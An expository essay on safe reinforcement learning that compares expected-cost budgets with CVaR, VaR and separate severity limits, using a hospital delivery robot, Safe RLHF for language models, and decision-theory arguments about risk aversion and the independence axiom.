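# Tail-Risk Cost Constraints for Safe AI: CVaR Compared with Expected Harm

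## Safety costs and the expected-cost budget

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring more of a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which rises with harm and is zero when nothing bad happens. Designers usually set a budget for the average cost, and training looks for the behaviour with the highest reward that stays within it. Some researchers limit the worst cases instead, most often through conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the mean cost over the worst fraction of cases.

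Suppose a robot carries parcels through hospital corridors. Several times a second, it reads its sensors and chooses a speed and a direction. Its policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible choice, given the sensor readings. One delivery, from the loading bay to the ward, is an episode. The robot earns a reward for getting closer to the ward and a larger one for arriving. It incurs a cost of 1 each time it brushes a wall and a cost of 1,000 if it hits a person. The designer chose this 1,000 to 1 ratio by judgement rather than measurement.

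### A budget in place of a penalty

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue against the simple approach of subtracting harm from reward at a fixed rate and training on the difference. A designer may know which outcome is acceptable, such as one wall brush every other delivery, but cannot work out before training which penalty will produce it. The robot learns to scrape along the walls if the penalty is too small, and may learn nothing if it is too large, because it can avoid hitting anyone by staying in the loading bay. A fixed penalty also ignores any requirement to stay safe during training.

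OpenAI's *Safety Gym* announcement (2019) uses the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and the fares are high enough, reckless driving can be profitable. Constrained training instead fixes the acceptable collision rate and adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

A budget assumes that a safety requirement has a saturation point, past which a lower cost makes the system no safer in any useful sense. Ray and colleagues hold that this is generally true. It seems right for wall brushes but is much harder to accept for collisions with people. Yet once the average cost is under budget, the constraint gives no reason to reduce collisions from one in 10,000 deliveries to none.

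Another objection is that someone still has to write the cost function, so constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour elsewhere. Ray and colleagues reply that human data can supply costs just as it supplies rewards. They also conjecture that costs will transfer between tasks better than rewards, because a cost for striking a human matters whatever the robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product has little bearing on the next. This is a fair defence of keeping costs and rewards separate, but it does not settle how large the cost of striking a human should be.

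### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard formal version is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A Markov decision process describes a task by its states, the actions available, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward for each step. "Markov" means that once the current state and action are known, earlier history does not affect these probabilities. The constrained version adds a cost function and a budget. Researchers usually trace it to Eitan Altman's 1999 book. Routledge, the publisher, describes the book as a study of a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delays low and throughput high. The controller optimises one objective subject to inequality constraints on the others.

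For the robot the problem reads

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d,$$

$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\Big],\qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t\Big].$$

- $\pi$ is the policy, and the maximum runs over all the policies that training could reach.
- $\tau$ is one episode, the complete record of a delivery. The notation $\tau\sim\pi$ means that episodes come from running $\pi$, with chance entering through the corridors, the people in them and the policy's own random choices.
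- $t$ counts the steps, $T$ is the number of steps in the episode, and $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and the cost at step $t$.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the expectation, the average over all possible episodes weighted by their probability.
- $J_R$ is the expected return (total reward), $J_C$ the expected cost, and $d$ the budget.

The condition $J_C(\pi)\le d$ is the expected-cost constraint. Ray and colleagues set $d=25$ for episodes of 1,000 steps, with a cost of 1 for each unsafe step, so a policy may be unsafe on 2.5% of its steps on average. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, use the same numbers and point out that the budget does not limit the cost of any single step or episode.

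Many papers discount future costs. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) multiplies the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Discounting is convenient for the mathematics but slightly odd for safety, because later harm counts for less. With $\gamma=0.99$, a collision of cost 1,000 at step 500 adds only about 6.6 to the sum. Tetteh and Fleming train with discounted targets but evaluate with undiscounted totals. Here, an episode's cost means the undiscounted total unless a method discounts it.

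The general definition in Achiam and colleagues allows any number of cost functions, each with its own limit, and newer algorithms such as *CSPO* (2026) start from the same definition. Wall brushes and collisions can therefore have separate limits, though in practice researchers often add such costs together. The Safety Gym simulator, for example, reports a separate cost for each kind of unsafe object, but Ray and colleagues combined them all into a single constraint for their benchmark.

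### How a multiplier enforces the budget

Most of the training methods in question turn the constrained problem into an unconstrained one with an adjustable price on cost. The price is the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, and the new problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big).$$

Training alternates between two moves. With $\lambda$ held still, the policy improves on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. Then the algorithm estimates the mean cost $\hat J_C$ from recent episodes and updates the price,

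$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_C-d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls $\lambda$ "a learned price of constraint violation", which is a good way to think about it.

Suppose the hospital allows an expected cost of $d=0.5$ per delivery, the current multiplier is $\lambda=2$, the step size is $\eta=5$, and the last batch of deliveries had a mean cost of 0.9. The new multiplier is $2+5\times(0.9-0.5)=4$. Suppose also that cutting corners saves time worth 0.3 in reward per delivery but adds 0.1 to the expected cost. Training reinforced this habit under the old multiplier, when its net value was $0.3-2\times0.1=0.1$, but discourages it under the new one, because its net value is now $0.3-4\times0.1=-0.1$. If the next batch is under budget, with a mean cost of 0.4, the multiplier falls to $4+5\times(0.4-0.5)=3.5$.

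The policy and multiplier updates can keep reacting to each other without settling. If the multiplier reacts slowly, the policy exceeds the cost budget for a long time; if it reacts sharply, the policy becomes too cautious. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that part of this instability exists even with perfect cost estimates. For a fixed policy with mean cost $c$ and budget $d$, the multiplier's objective is $\lambda(d-c)$, which is linear in $\lambda$, so the exact solution jumps from zero to the largest permitted value as soon as $c$ exceeds $d$.

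The update above accumulates past violations, which control engineers call integral control. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) adds a term for the current violation, which speeds the response and damps the oscillations, and a term for how fast the cost is rising. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) goes further by keeping a running estimate of disturbances and cancelling them in the update. Both methods make the Lagrange multiplier steadier, but they still constrain the mean cost.

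The basic version largely kept to the budget in tests by Ray and colleagues, but its performance fell sharply. They used 18 navigation tasks, with three training runs on each, and scored every method against PPO, a standard training algorithm that ignores cost. PPO with a multiplier kept 24% of PPO's return and cut the excess over the budget to 2.6% of PPO's. Achiam and colleagues' algorithm, which solves a small constrained problem at every update instead of maintaining a multiplier between updates, kept 78% of the return but also 59% of the excess.

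Lagrangian methods don't guarantee that a policy will meet its expected-cost budget, however. When Tetteh and Fleming evaluated three of them on one of the navigation tasks, the mean costs were between 47 and 55 against a budget of 25. When a policy fails to protect people from rare severe harm, the reason may therefore be that it never met even its average budget.

### Adding up within an episode, then across episodes

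Computing $J_C$ involves summing the costs in an episode and then taking the expectation of that total. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses separate symbols for the total and its expectation.

The first operation adds the harms within an episode into one number. Three wall brushes make a cost of 3. If a robot wedges itself against a wall and keeps driving, a thousand wall brushes make a cost of 1,000, the same as hitting a person, so the episode total alone cannot distinguish these two deliveries. Safety Gym loses information even before this addition, because its cost is 1 for each step with an unsafe interaction, whatever the source or force. A robot that stays in a forbidden zone for 40 steps gets a cost of 40, while a robot that strikes a moving object for a single step gets a cost of 1.

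The second operation averages the totals over episodes. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its mean is 10, within a budget of 25, although one episode in ten costs four times the budget. For the hospital robot, a mean of 0.5 could come from one wall brush in every second delivery, or from one injured person in every 2,000 deliveries and no wall brushes. The multiplier update comes after both operations and uses only the single number $\hat J_C-d$, so two policies with the same mean change the multiplier by the same amount.

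A remedy's effect depends on which of the two operations it changes. CVaR computed on episode totals changes the second, averaging over only the worst episodes instead of all of them. It leaves the first unchanged, so the wedged robot and the injured person still look the same. Separate severity limits change the first operation by keeping wall brushes and collisions in different totals, but each total is still averaged over all episodes unless someone also changes the second.

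### The same constraint for language models

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied this form to language models. The policy is the model, the episode is one response to one prompt, and a learned network called the cost model, rather than a programmed rule, scores how harmful the response is. Positive scores mean harmful and negative scores mean harmless. A second network scores helpfulness and supplies the reward. Dai and colleagues first require a cost of at most zero for every response, then replace this with a limit on the mean cost, because guaranteeing safety for all possible responses is hard with reinforcement learning. The budget was 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the other two, and they enforced it with a multiplier adjusted using a moving average of the cost scores. On their own evaluation prompts, the share of responses that human annotators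 labelled harmful fell from 53.08% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45% after the third round. This drop cannot be attributed to the constraint alone, because each round also added new annotations and the later rounds added prompts from deliberate attacks on the model. Better evidence for the constraint comes from a narrower comparison, in which Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100 and found that none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable multiplier.

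With language models, the method still combines different harms into one cost and averages costs across responses, but both steps change. The cost model gives the whole response one score, so any weighing of several harms happens inside a neural network, and no designer sets a ratio of 1,000 to 1. Costs can also be negative, which makes the averaging more forgiving than it was for the robot. Under a budget of zero, nine harmless responses at −1 offset one harmful response at +9.

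Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address a different weakness, the lack of any guarantee that the finished model meets its budget. They test the model on held-out prompts and reject it unless a statistical upper bound on its cost, still measured as a mean, is within the budget.

Critics have objected for years to constraining only the mean cost. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, call it hazardous to constrain the expected cost without considering the tail of the distribution. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that an expected-cost constraint treats infrequent severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. A tail constraint is the best-known answer. Does it protect against rare severe harm, and does it do so better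 than separate severity limits, which give minor and severe harm their own cost signals and budgets so that a reduction in one can't offset an increase in the other?

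## Why an expected-cost budget can hide rare severe harm

Take two policies for the hospital robot. Under policy A, a delivery costs 1,000 with probability 0.0001 and 1 with probability 0.3. Under policy B, a delivery costs 2 with probability 0.1 and 1 with probability 0.2. All other deliveries cost nothing. In the hospital's terms, A hits a person in one delivery out of 10,000 and brushes a wall in three out of ten. B never hits anyone but makes more wall brushes in total. Their mean costs are

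$$J_C(A)=0.0001\times 1000+0.3\times 1=0.4,$$

$$J_C(B)=0.1\times 2+0.2\times 1=0.4.$$

A budget of $d=0.5$ passes both, and if A delivers slightly faster, training will prefer A.

Over 10,000 deliveries, A brushes a wall about 3,000 times and hits one person, while B brushes a wall about 4,000 times. At the designer's ratio of 1,000 to 1, the 1,000 brushes that A avoids exactly offset the person it hits. A's collision rate could even double to one in 5,000 before its mean cost reached the limit of 0.5.

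### Three complaints about the mean

Eckel and colleagues object that an expected-cost constraint treats infrequent severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. This objection contains two complaints, and people often add a third.

Adding wall brushes and collisions together lets a reduction in one offset an increase in the other at a fixed rate. This happens outside robotics too. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built an audit that checks software agents based on language models for violations such as opening an unauthorised file. The audit sorts violations into low and high severity, gives each level a weight and subtracts the weighted total from a perfect score. Whatever the weights are, some fixed number of low-severity violations lowers the score as much as one high-severity violation.

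The mean also ignores how cost is spread over episodes, which can matter even with only one kind of harm. A thousand wall brushes over a thousand deliveries are a nuisance, but a thousand in one delivery probably mean a wrecked robot. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Jung, Cho and colleagues, gives the example of a car choosing between two roads. The first road has a lower mean cost but a longer tail, so it is more likely to produce a cost above 10. If a cost above 10 is a catastrophe, a driver who compares the means will pick the road where catastrophe is more likely.

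The last complaint is that many cost functions, like Safety Gym's, do not measure severity. In the locomotion tasks that Tetteh and Fleming used, for example, the cost is 1 whenever the robot exceeds a speed limit, no matter by how much. Suppose the hospital robot also incurred a cost of 1 for any contact, whether with a wall or a person. A's mean cost would fall to 0.3001 while B's stayed at 0.4, so A would look like the safer policy.

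A tail measure such as CVaR solves the problem of spread but only part of the problem with the exchange rate. Severe episodes get more weight if they land in the tail, but the 1,000 to 1 ratio still applies there, and CVaR over the worst 10% of deliveries is 1.999 for A and 2 for B. CVaR also can't make up for a cost function that leaves out severity. If every contact costs 1, A has a lower CVaR than B whatever fraction of worst cases the designer chooses.

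### The argument premise by premise

The case against the mean goes roughly like this:

1. The cost numbers correctly describe how bad each outcome is.
2. An expected-cost budget accepts A whenever it accepts B.
3. A is less acceptable than B.
4. So an expected-cost budget can give the wrong verdict even when its cost numbers are right.

Premise 2 is true by arithmetic, but an expected-cost budget still limits rare severe harm. Since the robot's costs are never negative, a mean of at most 0.5 implies, by Markov's inequality, that a cost of 1,000 can occur in at most $0.5/1000$ of deliveries, or one in 2,000. The budget can hide harm this severe only at or below that rate. This bound does not apply to language models when their costs can be negative.

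The argument also raises the factual question of whether training ever produces policies like A. Training can produce large gaps between the mean and the tail. One policy that Tetteh and Fleming trained had a mean cost of 20, under its budget of 25, but a mean of 204 over its worst tenth of episodes. Those costs came from long runs of minor violations, so the example supports the complaint about spread but has little to do with severity.

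Most people would accept premise 3 at once, but it is hard to reconcile with premise 1. If 1,000 is the right number, then hitting a person is exactly as bad as a thousand wall brushes, and over many deliveries A and B do the same amount of harm. Someone who still thinks A is worse can argue that 1,000 is too low, that the spread of harm matters as well as its amount, or that a safety limit was never meant to measure how good a policy is overall. These responses lead to quite different remedies.

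### Raising the cost of a catastrophe

If a cost of 1,000 for hitting a person is too low, the natural fix is to raise it. At 10,000, A's mean becomes $0.0001\times 10{,}000+0.3=1.3$, which exceeds the budget, while B's mean stays at 0.4. Any cost above 2,000 is enough to put A over the budget.

| Cost of hitting a person | Mean cost of A | Within the budget of 0.5? | Highest collision rate allowed if there are no wall brushes |
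|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4 | Yes | 1 in 2,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | Just | 1 in 4,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.3 | No | 1 in 20,000 |
| 100,000 | 10.3 | No | 1 in 200,000 |

This is a good reply, because it needs no new algorithm and a designer can calculate the cost from a tolerable collision rate. For example, to allow at most one collision in a million deliveries under a budget of 0.5, the designer should set the cost at 500,000. Researchers on self-driving cars already scale their penalties in a similar way. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes penalties that depend on whether the car hits a pedestrian, a vehicle or a static obstacle, on the damage, or on the car's speed. *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses a penalty of $1000\times(v^2+0.5)$ for a collision at speed $v$. The penalty is 500 at almost no speed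 and 36,500 at the car's top speed of 6 metres per second, compared with 4 for changing lanes.

If a severe harm is assigned a higher cost, the robot must avoid more minor harms to offset it, but it can still do so. Suppose hitting a person costs 2,500, which gives A a mean cost of 0.55. The robot can get back within budget by brushing walls in 25% of deliveries instead of 30%, while still hitting as many people.

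Choosing the number is hard, too. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) checked what published reward functions for self-driving cars imply about acceptable risk, and could do the calculation for nine of them. They first compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the higher score to the car that crashes.

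Knox and colleagues next calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. For the hospital robot, suppose a completed delivery is worth 1, staying in the loading bay is worth 0, and a delivery that hits someone is worth −1,000. The two options then break even at one collision in 1,001 trips, so even this severe-sounding penalty favors sending out a robot that hits people slightly less often than that. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would have scored driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where this hardly matters. Probably nobody chose these rates on purpose, since all eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car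 learned to drive satisfactorily.

Knox and colleagues suggest using money as the common unit. Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, and the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life. If a wall brush does $100 of damage, one death equals 116,000 brushes. This at least gives the designer a number to defend. But a hospital robot is much more likely to break someone's hip than to kill them, and the designer still needs a price for a broken hip.

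Some people will deny that a common unit exists. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single reward signal cannot express goals that involve incommensurable values. If a designer believes that no number of wall brushes could outweigh an injury, no finite cost for an injury is high enough, and they need the kind of lexicographic priority that *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) formalises.

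Even with the right cost for a collision, training is difficult because collisions are rare. About 90% of batches of 1,000 deliveries under A contain no collision with a person. If a collision has a cost of 10,000, these batches have a mean cost of about 0.3, while a batch with one collision has a mean of about 10.3. With the earlier step size of 5, the multiplier falls by 1 after a typical batch and rises by 49 after a batch with a collision. So after most batches, training lowers the penalty on harm even though the policy is well over its budget. Training with a tail constraint suffers from the same shortage of severe events, so this difficulty is not a reason to prefer one.

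*Closing the Planning-Learning Loop* reports a related problem. With such a large collision penalty, the predicted value of a situation changed abruptly near collisions, which made it hard for a network to learn. The paper therefore predicts collision penalties separately from the rewards for speed and smoothness. Knox and colleagues suggest keeping a heavy penalty from teaching the car not to move by starting from a better policy, or by starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

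Finally, raising the cost of a catastrophe has no effect if a later part of the system caps it. If the training code caps every cost at 10, A's mean is $0.0001\times 10+0.3=0.301$, whether the designer set the cost at 1,000 or 1,000,000. A learned cost model has no separate catastrophe cost for the designer to raise, and multiplying all its scores by ten leaves the ratio between minor and severe harms unchanged. To change that ratio, the developer would have to train the cost model differently.

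### The expected-utility objection

If the designer solves these problems and every cost accurately measures how bad the outcome is, there is a serious argument that the mean is the right quantity to use and that a tail measure makes things worse.

The case for using expected harm rests on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out the theorem's four axioms for preferences among gambles. Completeness means that, given any two gambles, a person prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity means that if someone prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good to them as the banana. Independence means that a possibility common to two gambles should not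 affect the choice between them. Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function, and a true measure of harm is such a function with its sign reversed.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) explains that, under expected utility, an outcome with probability $p$ and utility $u$ must count exactly as much as one with half the probability and twice the utility. By the same rule, a cost of 1,000 with probability 0.0001 counts as much as a cost of 1 with probability 0.1. If the cost of 1,000 already reflects how bad it is to hit a person, giving that outcome extra weight for its severity counts the severity twice.

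The controversial axiom is independence. Bowling and colleagues illustrate it with someone who prefers an apple to a banana and is offered two coins with the same chance of heads. One coin gives an apple on heads, the other gives a banana on heads, and both give chocolate on tails. Under independence, this person should choose the coin with the apple, however likely heads is, because the chocolate is the same either way.

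CVaR violates independence. Suppose the robot can take a corridor, which always costs 1, or a lift, which costs 3 with probability 0.25 and otherwise nothing. If the designer judges each route by its mean cost over the worst half of deliveries, the corridor scores 1 and the lift scores 1.5, so the robot should take the corridor. Now suppose the hospital tosses a coin before each delivery and cancels it on tails, at no cost. The corridor still scores 1, because half of all deliveries cost 1. The lift costs 3 in only 12.5% of deliveries, so it scores $0.125\times 3/0.5=0.75$. The robot should now take the lift, although the coin toss is the same for both routes. The lift has the lower mean cost over all deliveries with or without the coin toss.

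### Caring about the spread of outcomes

One answer is that independence asks too much. The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, defends people who break it, starting from a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most of them also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Each choice seems sensible, but no utility function allows both. Writing $u_0$, $u_1$ and $u_5$ for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million, the first choice requires

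$$0.1\,u_5+0.01\,u_0>0.11\,u_1,$$

and the second requires the reverse. The two pairs of gambles differ only in that both options in the second pair have an 89% chance of $1 million where both options in the first have an 89% chance of nothing, and by independence this shared part should not matter.

Buchak explains that people can be cautious for two different reasons. Alice prefers $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing because she needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values the second $50 as much as the first but would rather have something for certain than risk getting nothing. Expected utility theory can account for Bob's choice only by assuming that, like Alice, he values the second $50 less. Raising the cost of hitting a person makes the robot cautious in Alice's way, by changing the value of an outcome, while a tail constraint makes it cautious in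 Bob's way, by giving the worst outcomes more weight.

The Alice solution has odd consequences if one uses it for Bob's reasons. Buchak cites a result by the economist Matthew Rabin about someone who would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich they were. Expected utility theory can explain this refusal only if the same person would also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all, and hardly anyone is that cautious.

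Quiggin (1982), in *A theory of anticipated utility*, had already introduced a way to represent people like Bob. It is now usually called rank-dependent utility, because the weight on an outcome depends on its place in the order from worst to best as well as on its probability. Quiggin and Wakker (1994), in *The Axiomatic Basis of Anticipated Utility*, later repaired a mathematical flaw in its axioms. Buchak's version, risk-weighted expected utility, starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement:

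$$\mathrm{REU}=u_1+\sum_{i=2}^{n} r(p_i)\,(u_i-u_{i-1}).$$

Here $u_1,\dots,u_n$ are the utilities of the outcomes from worst to best, $p_i$ is the probability of doing at least as well as $u_i$, and the risk function $r$ sets how much weight a chance of improvement gets. With $r(p)=p$, this is ordinary expected utility. With $r(p)=p^2$, an even chance of improvement gets a weight of only one quarter, so Bob values a coin flip for $100 at $25 and takes the certain $50 instead.

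This answers the double-counting objection. Severity goes into $u$, while $r$ depends only on probabilities, so someone can measure harm perfectly and still care how a policy spreads it. But only strong risk aversion clearly separates A from B. If utility is minus the cost, $r(p)=p^2$ gives −0.71 for A and −0.70 for B, while the much steeper $r(p)=p^{10}$ gives −1.97 and −1.62. If hitting a person really is only 1,000 times as bad as brushing a wall, someone moderately averse to risk has little reason to care which policy the hospital uses. I suspect that most people who object strongly to A do so because they don't accept that ratio.

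These theories do not single out CVaR either. CVaR resembles the theory in *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk* (Yaari, 1987), which replaces independence for mixtures of probabilities with independence for mixtures of payments. Like that theory, CVaR leaves the costs as they are and reweights the probabilities. But it gives no weight to differences outside the worst cases, whereas *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) requires $r$ to give a more probable event a higher weight. For example, raising the chance of a harmless delivery from 50% to 80% has no value under CVaR over the worst 10%.

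The dispute over independence is still open. Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. A common way to do this is to redescribe the outcomes, so that getting nothing after turning down a certain million counts as worse than simply getting nothing. This may work for people, but it would be awkward for a robot whose cost function scores what happened in a delivery, because the score would also have to depend on what might have happened instead.

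Evidence about people's preferences does not settle the matter either. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* notes that people are mostly risk-averse, but that some dislike variance because they think very improbable events should not count. Someone with that attitude might ignore A's one collision in 10,000 deliveries. Also, Buchak's theory is about how people may pursue their own ends, and the patients in the corridor did not choose the robot's policy.

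### Doubt about the numbers

Doubt about the true cost of a severe outcome can be a reason to raise the cost assigned to it, and expected utility theory handles this without difficulty. Suppose the designer thinks that 1,000 and 100,000 are equally likely to be the right cost for hitting a person. The average is 50,500, which gives A a mean of 5.35, so an ordinary expected-cost budget rejects it. This weakens a more practical defence of tail constraints, which is that extra caution about the tail makes up for not knowing the true cost.

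Tail measures have an advantage only where the designer can't produce such an average but can still rank the outcomes. People can easily agree that hitting a person is worse than brushing a wall without agreeing how much worse, and the ranking alone is enough to identify the worst 0.01% of A's deliveries. But CVaR then averages the costs of those deliveries, so it again depends on the doubtful figure of 1,000.

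### A limit on what the robot may do

I think the best answer is that a safety constraint need not be a preference. A hospital may allow a robot in its corridors only if it hits a person in fewer than one delivery in 100,000. A breaks this rule and B does not. The hospital can apply the rule without deciding how many wall brushes equal an injury, or claiming that a robot just inside the limit is much better than one just outside it. Jung and colleagues take a similar view of constraints, writing that the aim for a self-driving car is to limit the probability of an accident itself.

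Expected-cost budgets also violate independence, so they need this defence as much as tail constraints do. Suppose a fast policy earns a reward of 10 at a mean cost of 1, and a slow one earns 5 at a mean cost of 0.4. Under a budget of 0.5, only the slow policy is allowed. If the hospital's coin then cancels half of the deliveries, for no reward and no cost, the fast policy earns 5 at a mean cost of 0.5. It is now allowed and preferred to the slow policy, which earns 2.5, so the choice reverses as it did with CVaR. Bowling and colleagues show the same reversal with a different small example, and show that an expected-cost constraint can violate continuity as well. Anyone who rejects tail constraints because of independence should therefore reject expected-cost budgets too, and go back to subtracting harm from reward at a fixed rate, even though the right rate is hard to find before training.

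The form of a constraint should follow from what the hospital wants to forbid. Jung and colleagues point out that an insurance company setting a premium cares about the average size of the bad cases, which CVaR measures, while a company building a self-driving car needs to guarantee a limit on how often accidents happen. The hospital's rule also limits frequency, so it doesn't need a tail measure. The hospital can give the robot a separate cost signal that is 1 for a delivery in which it hits a person and 0 otherwise. The mean of this signal is the probability of hitting someone, so an ordinary expected-cost constraint on it, with a budget of 0.00001, expresses the hospital's rule.

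## Value-at-risk, CVaR and related tail measures

The hospital's rule about collisions fixes an outcome and limits how often it may happen. Value-at-risk (VaR) works the other way round. The designer fixes a frequency, the tail fraction $\alpha$, and VaR is the cost that deliveries exceed no more often than that. With $C$ for the cost of one delivery,

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C)=\min\{c:\;P(C>c)\le\alpha\}.$$

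Under policy A, 30.01% of deliveries cost more than 0 but only 0.01% cost more than 1, so VaR at $\alpha=0.1$ is 1. Under policy B, 30% cost more than 0 and exactly 10% cost more than 1, so its VaR is also 1.

VaR and CVaR come from finance, where $C$ is the loss on a portfolio. Many papers give the confidence level $1-\alpha$ instead of the tail fraction. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, mention 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as common choices, which correspond to tail fractions of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. They also show that if losses are normally distributed and the investor's minimum-return requirement is binding, the same portfolio minimises VaR, CVaR and variance. The choice of measure matters for lopsided distributions like A's, where $C$ is 0 or 1 for almost every delivery and 1,000 for a very few.

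A VaR constraint limits how often the cost $C$ exceeds $d$, because $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C)\le d$ is equivalent to $P(C>d)\le\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.00001$ and $d=999$, at most one delivery in 100,000 may have $C\ge 1{,}000$. This is close to the hospital's rule, as long as wall brushes alone never add up to 1,000.

VaR does not depend on how far costs exceed it. A's VaR at $\alpha=0.1$ would still be 1 even if hitting a person cost a million. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, call this "a very serious shortcoming". VaR can also jump after a tiny change in $\alpha$. For example, B's VaR is 1 at $\alpha=0.1$ and 2 at $\alpha=0.0999$.

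### CVaR when many costs are equal

CVaR is the mean cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of deliveries. If costs varied continuously, it would equal the mean of all costs above VaR, but 30% of A's deliveries cost exactly 1. A's worst 10% therefore consists of the 0.01% of deliveries that involve a collision and another 9.99% taken from those that cost 1. Because these all cost the same, it doesn't matter which ones are counted.

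Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, give a formula that handles ties. ("Expected shortfall" is another name for CVaR.) In terms of costs, and with $v=\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C)$, it reads

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[C\,\mathbf{1}\{C>v\}\big]+v\,\big(\alpha-P(C>v)\big)\Big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{C>v\}$ is 1 if the cost exceeds $v$ and 0 otherwise. The first term adds up the costs above VaR, and the second fills the rest of the tail with deliveries that cost exactly $v$. At $\alpha=0.1$ this gives

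$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(A)=\frac{0.0001\times1000+1\times(0.1-0.0001)}{0.1}=1.999,$$

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(B)=\frac{0.1\times2+1\times(0.1-0.1)}{0.1}=2.$$

CVaR is also the average of VaR over all tail fractions from 0 to $\alpha$. A small change in $\alpha$ therefore changes CVaR only slightly, even where VaR jumps.

Rockafellar and Uryasev's 2002 paper compares CVaR with two simpler averages that people often mistake for it: the mean of the costs strictly above VaR, which for A is 1,000, and the mean of the costs at or above VaR, which for A is $0.4/0.3001$, or about 1.33. CVaR always lies between the two. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) define CVaR in the same line as both the mean at or above VaR and the average of the quantiles in the tail, which for A would be 1.33 and 1.999. Their cost network averages quantiles, so it follows the second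 definition, which accounts for ties. The distinction matters in safe reinforcement learning because many cost functions count unsafe steps, and these whole-number costs often tie.

### CVaR as a minimum

The formula above requires VaR first. Rockafellar and Uryasev found another that does not:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_{t}\;\Big\{t+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-t)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $t$ is a trial threshold and $(C-t)_+$ is the part of the cost above it, or zero if the cost is below it. For A at $\alpha=0.1$, three trial values give

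- $t=0$: $0+0.4/0.1=4$
- $t=1$: $1+(0.0001\times999)/0.1=1.999$
- $t=2$: $2+(0.0001\times998)/0.1=2.998$

The smallest value, at $t=1$, is the CVaR, and the threshold that produces it is the VaR. When $t$ rises by a small amount, the first term rises by that amount, and the second falls by the same amount times $P(C>t)/\alpha$, because only deliveries that cost more than $t$ contribute to it. The total therefore falls as long as more than a fraction $\alpha$ of deliveries cost more than $t$, and rises once fewer do. For B at $\alpha=0.1$, exactly 10% of deliveries cost more than $t$ for any $t$ between 1 and 2, so the expression stays at 2 over the whole interval, and the VaR is the interval's left end.

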